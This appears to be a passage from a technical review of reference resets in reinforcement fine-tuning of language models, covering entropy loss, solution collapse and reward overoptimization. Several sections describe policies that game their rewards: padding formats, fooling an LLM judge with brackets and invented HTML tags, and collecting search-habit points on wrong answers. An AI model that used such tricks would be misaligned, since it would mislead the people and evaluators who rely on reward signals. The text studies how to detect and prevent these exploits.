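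*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain the loss of entropy. A small update that rewards one token raises entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H), where H is the current entropy, and lowers it if the probability is above that threshold. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, H is 0.61 and the threshold is 54%, so rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it. Since the policy mostly samples common tokens, rewarding its successes tends to make it more predictable. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that GRPO's objective leads to entropy collapse, while *DAPO*'s objective, which has the higher clipping limit, tends to preserve entropy. A reference reset doesn't change the clipping or which tokens the policy samples.

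More entropy is not always better. When the NVIDIA team tightened the clipping limit on how far the policy could lower the probability of bad tokens, entropy rose but learning got worse.

### Losing solutions that are equally correct

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark that measures the variety of a model's solutions. Entropy can't distinguish this from variety in wording. Each ModeBench problem has several correct solutions, and the answer checker identifies which one a model has found. The problems cover graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra (MathIR) and meal planning (PantryPlan). The main measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

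RL reduced this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five domains and three algorithms on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. All correct solutions earn the same reward, but one with a small early lead appears in more samples, gets more reinforcement and becomes still more common. As other solutions become rare, the updates that could bring them back shrink toward zero. Training with right-or-wrong rewards can therefore eliminate some correct solutions even while overall accuracy rises.

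d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is replay. They store one correct example of each solution that the policy finds during training, then keep training on the stored examples with equal weight. They compared replay with a KL penalty toward the initial model in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, testing six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The table shows the strongest penalty.

| Domain | Method | pass@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
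|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the initial model's correct answers already differed 91% of the time, and the penalty toward that model preserved this variety without hurting accuracy. On MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty could solve only a fifth of the problems in eight attempts, and neither method kept much variety. The penalty provides variety only if the initial model already has varied, correct answers.

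The experiment did not include resets, but it suggests that they might help on MathIR. Combined with β = 0.3, they would let the policy move beyond the weak initial model, in line with the theory's recommendation. On PantryPlan, resets could reduce the existing variety of solutions. Exact mirror-descent steps would preserve the proportions among correct solutions, but real training would change them by chance, and each reset would make those changes permanent.

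A larger run shows a collapse that a reference reset could not repair. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MathIR with MaxRL, an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. Pass@8 rose from 0.227 to 0.365 by update 576, then fell to zero by update 960 and stayed there until training ended at update 3,072. In the final test, none of 4,096 sampled answers was correct. With no correct answers, the reward provides no signal, and a reference reset doesn't change the policy's answers. A penalty toward the initial model would still provide a gradient toward a policy that solved some problems, but resetting the reference after the collapse would remove that gradient. Returning the policy's weights to update 576 would restore its correct answers at once. This was a single run, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

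### New solutions or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether long RL runs teach a model new solutions or only make it produce old ones more reliably. NVIDIA's model is a common test case because its training was long and included reference resets. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the model's pass@k before and after this training. The table shows results on a difficult set of graph-coloring puzzles.

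| Attempts per puzzle | Initial model | NVIDIA's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 96.0% |
| 16 | 58.2% | 100% |
| 128 | 88.1% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% |

*The Invisible Leash* lists this as a case where training expanded what the model can solve, though the initial model also solved every puzzle given enough attempts. The initial model could solve more than half of them within 16 attempts, the number NVIDIA sampled per prompt for most of training, so ordinary RL had correct answers to reinforce from the start. The paper also lists puzzles where it finds that the set of solutions shrank.

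Neither result is much evidence about resets, because there is no matching run without them. In theory, resets would make solutions the model can already produce more likely. An exact mirror-descent step multiplies each response's probability by a factor, so a response with zero probability stays at zero, and an extremely unlikely one takes many stages to become common. Huang and colleagues accordingly describe their goal as amplifying what the initial model can already do. A real model can generalize between problems, so it may learn answers it never sampled, but this can happen with or without a reset.

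Pass@k can also rise without any new solutions, because the model answers each problem correctly more often. The pass@16 gain with an EMA anchor, for example, shows that any loss of variety was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy, but it does not show that the policy explored more.

### How to isolate the effect of a reset

A modified version of the controlled comparison proposed earlier for NVIDIA's runs could also measure how a reset affects exploration. The team would start from a checkpoint where entropy has already fallen and keep three of the branches: continuing unchanged, resetting only the reference, and dropping the penalty. It would add a fourth branch that moves the policy halfway back to the initial model and keeps the initial model as the reference.

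Each branch with a penalty should run once with β = 0.0001 and once with a much larger value, such as 0.3. At the smaller value, the earlier estimate of the penalty's strength predicts almost no difference between the first three branches, so a clear difference would mean that the estimate leaves out something important. At the larger value, the theory predicts that the reference reset will outperform the unchanged branch.

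The team should record token entropy, the number of distinct correct solutions, and pass@k for k from 1 to about 2,000 on held-out problems. These should include some hard problems that the initial model solves in less than 1% of attempts. Small values of k would miss changes on the hard problems, because a solution with a probability of 0.1% has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 samples, but an 87% chance of appearing in 2,048.

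Just after the reference reset, all these measurements should match those of the unchanged branch, apart from sampling noise. A larger difference would suggest that the code changed the policy by mistake. Later, the branches should be compared both at equal numbers of steps and at equal pass@1, because a branch that learns faster may lose entropy simply by becoming more accurate. If the reference reset leads to more distinct solutions and higher pass@k at the same pass@1, it has improved exploration. If pass@1 rises faster but pass@2,000 falls, the reset has let the policy move further but reduced its coverage.

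## Resets when the reward is imperfect

The case for resets has so far mostly assumed that a higher reward means a better policy. With a proxy reward, the penalty toward the initial model is also meant to keep the policy near the kind of responses on which the proxy is reliable. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly use a fixed reference to limit overoptimization. A reference reset gives up some of this protection. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the proxy, the reset copies the exploit into the reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it.

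A variation on the earlier example shows how this could happen. The initial model gives a good answer 10% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The proxy scores a good answer 1, an exploit 2 and anything else 0, but only the good answers have any real value. The table shows the exact optimum at each stage, with β = 1 and a reset after every stage.

| Stage | Good answers | Exploits | Proxy reward | Local divergence |
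|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 20% | 80% | 1.79 | 0.11 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at the first row however long it trained. With resets, it improves for three stages and then mostly exploits the proxy. This change is hard to see in the logs, since the proxy reward rises throughout and the local divergence never reaches 0.2 nats. A fixed reference with β = 0.2 has the same optimum as stage 5, so resetting weakens the penalty just as lowering β does. The effect is less obvious with resets, though, and a team that resets on a schedule may not realize it is weakening the penalty.

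Resets also make the exploit harder to remove. Suppose the developers discover it after stage 5 and correct the proxy so that exploits score 0. If the reference is still the initial model, exploits make up less than 0.1% of answers at the new optimum, although good answers also fall back to 23%. If the reference is the stage 5 policy, exploits still make up 35% of answers after one more stage and 17% after two.

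The coverage guarantee for mirror descent doesn't help here because it protects the responses with the highest reward, which in this example are the exploits.

### The argument from flatness

The strongest evidence against this worry comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which found that resets can make the reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses. The paper's explanation depends on whether training ends at a flat or a sharp maximum of the reward. Small changes to the policy's weights lower the reward a lot at a sharp maximum but barely lower it at a flat one.

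The argument is that training that keeps the gradient small tends to end at flat maxima. A small change in the weights produces a small change in the responses, so at a flat maximum the proxy gives similar scores to similar responses. If the true reward also varies smoothly, a proxy that gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a flat maximum seldom produces such pairs, so the proxy makes fewer of these errors on the policy's responses.

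The last part of the argument has a precise form. Call two responses close if they lie within a distance δ of each other, and suppose that their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses are close but have proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's average loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

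2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

For example, suppose the true rewards of close responses differ by at most 0.2, but in 5% of sampled pairs the responses are close and their proxy scores differ by more than 2. The excess loss is then at least 0.011 nats.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, with Gaussian noise around an average response, but a language model picks discrete tokens. The proof also needs a measure of distance under which similar responses should get similar rewards. This assumption is reasonable for summaries but doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

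The argument also applies only to sharp errors, where the proxy gives very different scores to similar responses. A proxy that gives a slightly higher score for every extra sentence can be badly wrong without making such errors, and a flat maximum does not protect against this. The legal-reasoning run described at the start, whose answers grew longer as accuracy fell, may have involved an error of this kind. The researchers warn that favoring flatness could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not observe this.

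Resets are relevant because ordinary gradient training already tends slightly toward flat regions, mostly late in training. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose quickly after each reset. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the sharpness of the maximum, measured as the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the weights. The reward model's error on new responses also fell, so the next interval started with a more accurate reward model. These measurements show that flatness and accuracy improve together, but not that one causes the other.

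If the explanation is right, each reset should come after the gradient has shrunk substantially. That happens only after the reward has stopped rising, so the team recommends training past that point before each reset. A reset triggered by a sudden rise in KL divergence would instead copy the policy while it is still changing quickly.

### Gold reward on summarization

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts. The team trained the proxy reward models on 278,496 pairs of summaries labeled by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the dataset's reference summary.

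| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for the largest, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The results don't include the spread across random seeds, and, oddly, the smaller Pythia model ended up ahead of the larger one. Still, gains this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that resets generally lock in exploits.

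Resets made little difference to DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. Pythia 1B's win rate was 45.9% without resets and 45.5% with them. The team suggests this is because DPO has no separate reward model, and so no sharp maxima for resets to avoid.

The team also checked whether a weaker penalty could explain the gains. For Pythia 1B, none of the six fixed coefficients tested matched resets, and neither did the schedule described earlier, in which the coefficient falls as β/i.

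If all earlier intervals have converged, resets and the β/i schedule have more in common than their optimum. The objective after a reset is i times the objective with coefficient β/i, plus a constant, so both objectives rank all policies in the same order. Their gradients differ only in size, and Adam largely cancels such differences.

The advantage of resets must therefore come from differences between real and ideal training. The team's explanation is that a new reference holds the policy in the good region it has found. The KL estimate may also contribute. The team used the default in TRL, an open-source training library, which puts the k3 formula into the loss. Since k3's gradient follows the reverse divergence, the two methods don't have exactly the same optimum in practice.

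In Pythia 1B runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets also gave a higher gold reward at the same divergence from the initial model, and perhaps a higher final reward. The team chose 200 steps between resets because 400 took too much computation. This fits the flatness argument, but longer intervals also mean fewer resets in the same run, and so fewer chances to carry an exploit into the reference.

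### Weaker reward models and a direct alternative

Resets favor flat solutions only indirectly, so the team also tested explicit gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients. For each batch, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller, so the code adds a multiple of that difference to the update.

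This method needs no reference model and does not limit how far the policy moves. In one setup, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The team compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the training comparisons and later judged the results against reference answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole process three times, with a newly trained reward model each time.

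| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B, run 1 | 1.5B, run 2 | 1.5B, run 3 | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets did no better than a fixed reference overall. They did 3.6 points worse on the largest model and averaged 30.6% over the three 1.5B runs, compared with 30.4% for the fixed reference. They were clearly ahead only in run 3, which had the most accurate reward model, and slightly behind in the other two. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with the worry about exploits, since a weaker reward model has more errors to exploit.

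The test may also have been too short for resets. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval, and the team stopped every run early based on its win rate.

Gradient regularization was the more reliable method on AlpacaFarm, but it may not be the best on every task. In a small ablation on the summarization task, its highest win rate with Pythia 1B was 58.4%, compared with 78.1% for resets. This comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in length. Strong gradient regularization also made the reward model more accurate than it had been on the initial model's responses, an effect the team never saw with resets or a KL penalty.

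### The advice to keep the original reference

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives more cautious advice. It describes runs on one or a few GPUs, mostly with verifiable rewards. In one type of failure, "reference drift", the training reward and the KL divergence from the reference both keep rising while scores on held-out tasks fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

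Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001 and considers replacing the reference about every 100 steps safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. Otherwise, replacing it weakens the policy's tie to the base model's abilities, so it is better to keep the original reference and raise β or stop training earlier. The chapter's summary box omits this condition and lists replacing the reference every 100 steps among the fixes.

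The guide classifies reference drift as a failure observed or measured in its own runs, but the entry cites no comparison between a fixed and a moving reference, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but not that keeping the reference fixed solves it. The suggested minimum β of 0.001 would also hardly restrain a policy that gains a lot of reward by drifting, since by the earlier estimate it gives an average push of at most 0.002 per token.

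The two sources describe different kinds of training, so they conflict less than they seem to. The summarization runs used resets with β between 0.2 and 0.4 and let the reward level off before each reset. The penalty was strong enough to control what the policy could learn between resets. With β near 0.001, the penalty does little to stop the policy from learning almost any exploit, whether or not the reference is reset.

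In Verma's approach, a fixed reference also keeps the KL log useful for detecting drift. The guide suggests starting with a KL alarm at about 0.5. If the team replaces the reference every 100 steps, the KL may never reach that level, even in a run that drifts steadily. Logging cumulative divergence separately, as recommended earlier, would solve this problem without fixing the reference.

### Restarting the policy when the reward model changes

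In iterated RLHF, developers try to correct the proxy reward itself. After each round of training, they collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and train the policy again. They also have to decide which weights the policy should start from in each new round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three starting points for the policy. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on AlpacaFarm instructions and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs. Each of the four rounds used 6,000 PPO steps and comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and most configurations had eight random seeds.

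| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial model | Most robust, with improvement in each round |
| Between the last round's start and end | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover |
| Last policy | Overoptimized again in round 2, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

Restarting from the initial model resets the policy fully, while interpolating between the last round's starting and final weights resets it partially. When Wolf and colleagues interpolated, they also measured the KL penalty from the new starting point. Continuing from the last policy is equivalent to interpolating but keeping all of the last round's changes, so it amounts to a reference reset at the start of each round.

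The poor result from continuing training shows that correcting the reward model may not be enough to correct the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to low entropy after prolonged training. A retrained reward model can give an exploit a low score, but RL can reinforce something better only if the policy produces it. If nearly all the policy's samples are versions of the same exploit, it has little to learn from. Restarting from the initial model restores variety to the samples, which a reference reset doesn't do because it leaves the policy unchanged.

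This is good evidence for policy resets but weaker evidence against reference resets. With β = 0.0001, the penalty was so small that keeping the initial model as the reference probably wouldn't have helped the policy recover either. The small reward models also made the exploits unusually severe. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence exceeded about 200 nats. Interpolation improved substantially with a larger proxy reward model (160 million parameters), and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or beat full restarts after more rounds.

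A drawback of restarting is that every round has to repeat the optimization from the beginning. The gains also shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Still, when the reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds, no other starting point gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence. Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats of divergence.

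Elastic Reset's results on drift don't show how well it would work with an imperfect reward, because those experiments kept the reward model fixed. The moving average it resets the policy to might also preserve part of an exploit that the policy learned long before the reset. The partial returns that Wolf and colleagues tested had this problem, since they could not recover the worst runs.

### Rewards from programs and judges

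Resets should be safer with verifiable rewards, because a program that checks the final answer doesn't rely on learned preferences that could be exploited. The limited evidence is consistent with this. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, replacing the reference barely changed GRPO's scores and raised the score of a related algorithm, AGRO, from 41.48% to 45.07%.

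But verifiable rewards often check more than the final answer. In the grade-school math experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a correct answer earned up to 2 points, while using the right format and giving a whole number earned up to 3. A wrong answer could therefore earn 3 of the 5 available points. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on format and reached 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularization it reached 56.2%, though its formatting was slightly worse. With a KL penalty it reached only 44.2%, which shows that the penalty can reduce accuracy more than the exploit does.

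Verma describes a more damaging case, in which a 4-billion-parameter search agent earned reward for correct answers and for good search habits, such as basing its answer on the retrieved text. It could earn the reward for good habits even when the answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its average score for exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. Doubling its maximum response length did not prevent a later collapse.

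Verma fixed the reward by multiplying the points for search habits by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one. An advantage of programmed rewards is that developers can read the rule, find the loophole and close it. But if the team had reset the reference at step 1,000, the penalty would have kept pulling the policy toward the bad habits even after the correction.

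When another language model checks the outputs, the risks are closer to those of a learned reward. The gradient-regularization experiments also used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade math answers. Although the judge had the correct solution, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows the policy's true accuracy after training with this judge.

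| Policy | Before RL | No regularization | Fixed reference | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy was useful when trained with the fixed reference but almost never gave a right answer without it. The team did not test reference resets with either the judge or the format rewards. The evidence that resets improve the true reward therefore comes from RLHF, and it may not apply to a judge that a few stray symbols can mislead.

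### Signs that a reset is locking in an exploit

The clearest sign of reward overoptimization is that the proxy reward keeps rising after a reset while an independent measure of quality falls. This measure can be accuracy on held-out tasks, scores from a gold reward model or human ratings. It must not be part of the reward, and ideally the team should not use it to choose other training settings.

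A small test set can easily hide the decline. Verma's search agent was tested on about 36 questions, which gives a standard error of about 8 points, more than the agent's accuracy dropped during the reward-hacking run. The agent peaked at 66.7% on that test but scored 44.0% on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a standard question-answering test.

Average scores can also hide exploits that affect only some responses. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high divergence, which the averages did not fully capture. A team could check the responses with the highest proxy scores separately, since training reinforces these most.

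Reading samples can reveal exploits that no existing test covers. Warning signs include repeated text, odd symbols, answers that grow longer without becoming more accurate, and reasoning that people can no longer follow. Logging each part of the reward separately also helps. If the format score approaches its maximum while correctness stays flat, the policy has learned to format its answers but not to make them more accurate.

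A growing gradient can also be a warning of exploitation. In the runs with a language-model judge, the gradient grew as the exploitation began. However, a small gradient doesn't rule out a problem, because the policy may have converged to an exploit in a region where the reward is flat.

It is safest to make these checks before copying the policy into the reference. The team can compare the candidate with the previous reference on the same held-out problems and postpone the reset if quality has fallen. It should also keep several older checkpoints in case it notices a decline late. In the example at the start of this section, good answers drop only from 61% to 58% between stages 3 and 4, while exploits rise from 12% to 32%. The team might notice the decline only at stage 5, when the stage 4 reference already contains the exploit.

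Resetting the reference alone is the wrong remedy for a drop in quality. If an exploit caused the drop, the team should correct the reward and return both the policy and the reference to a checkpoint from before the exploit became common.
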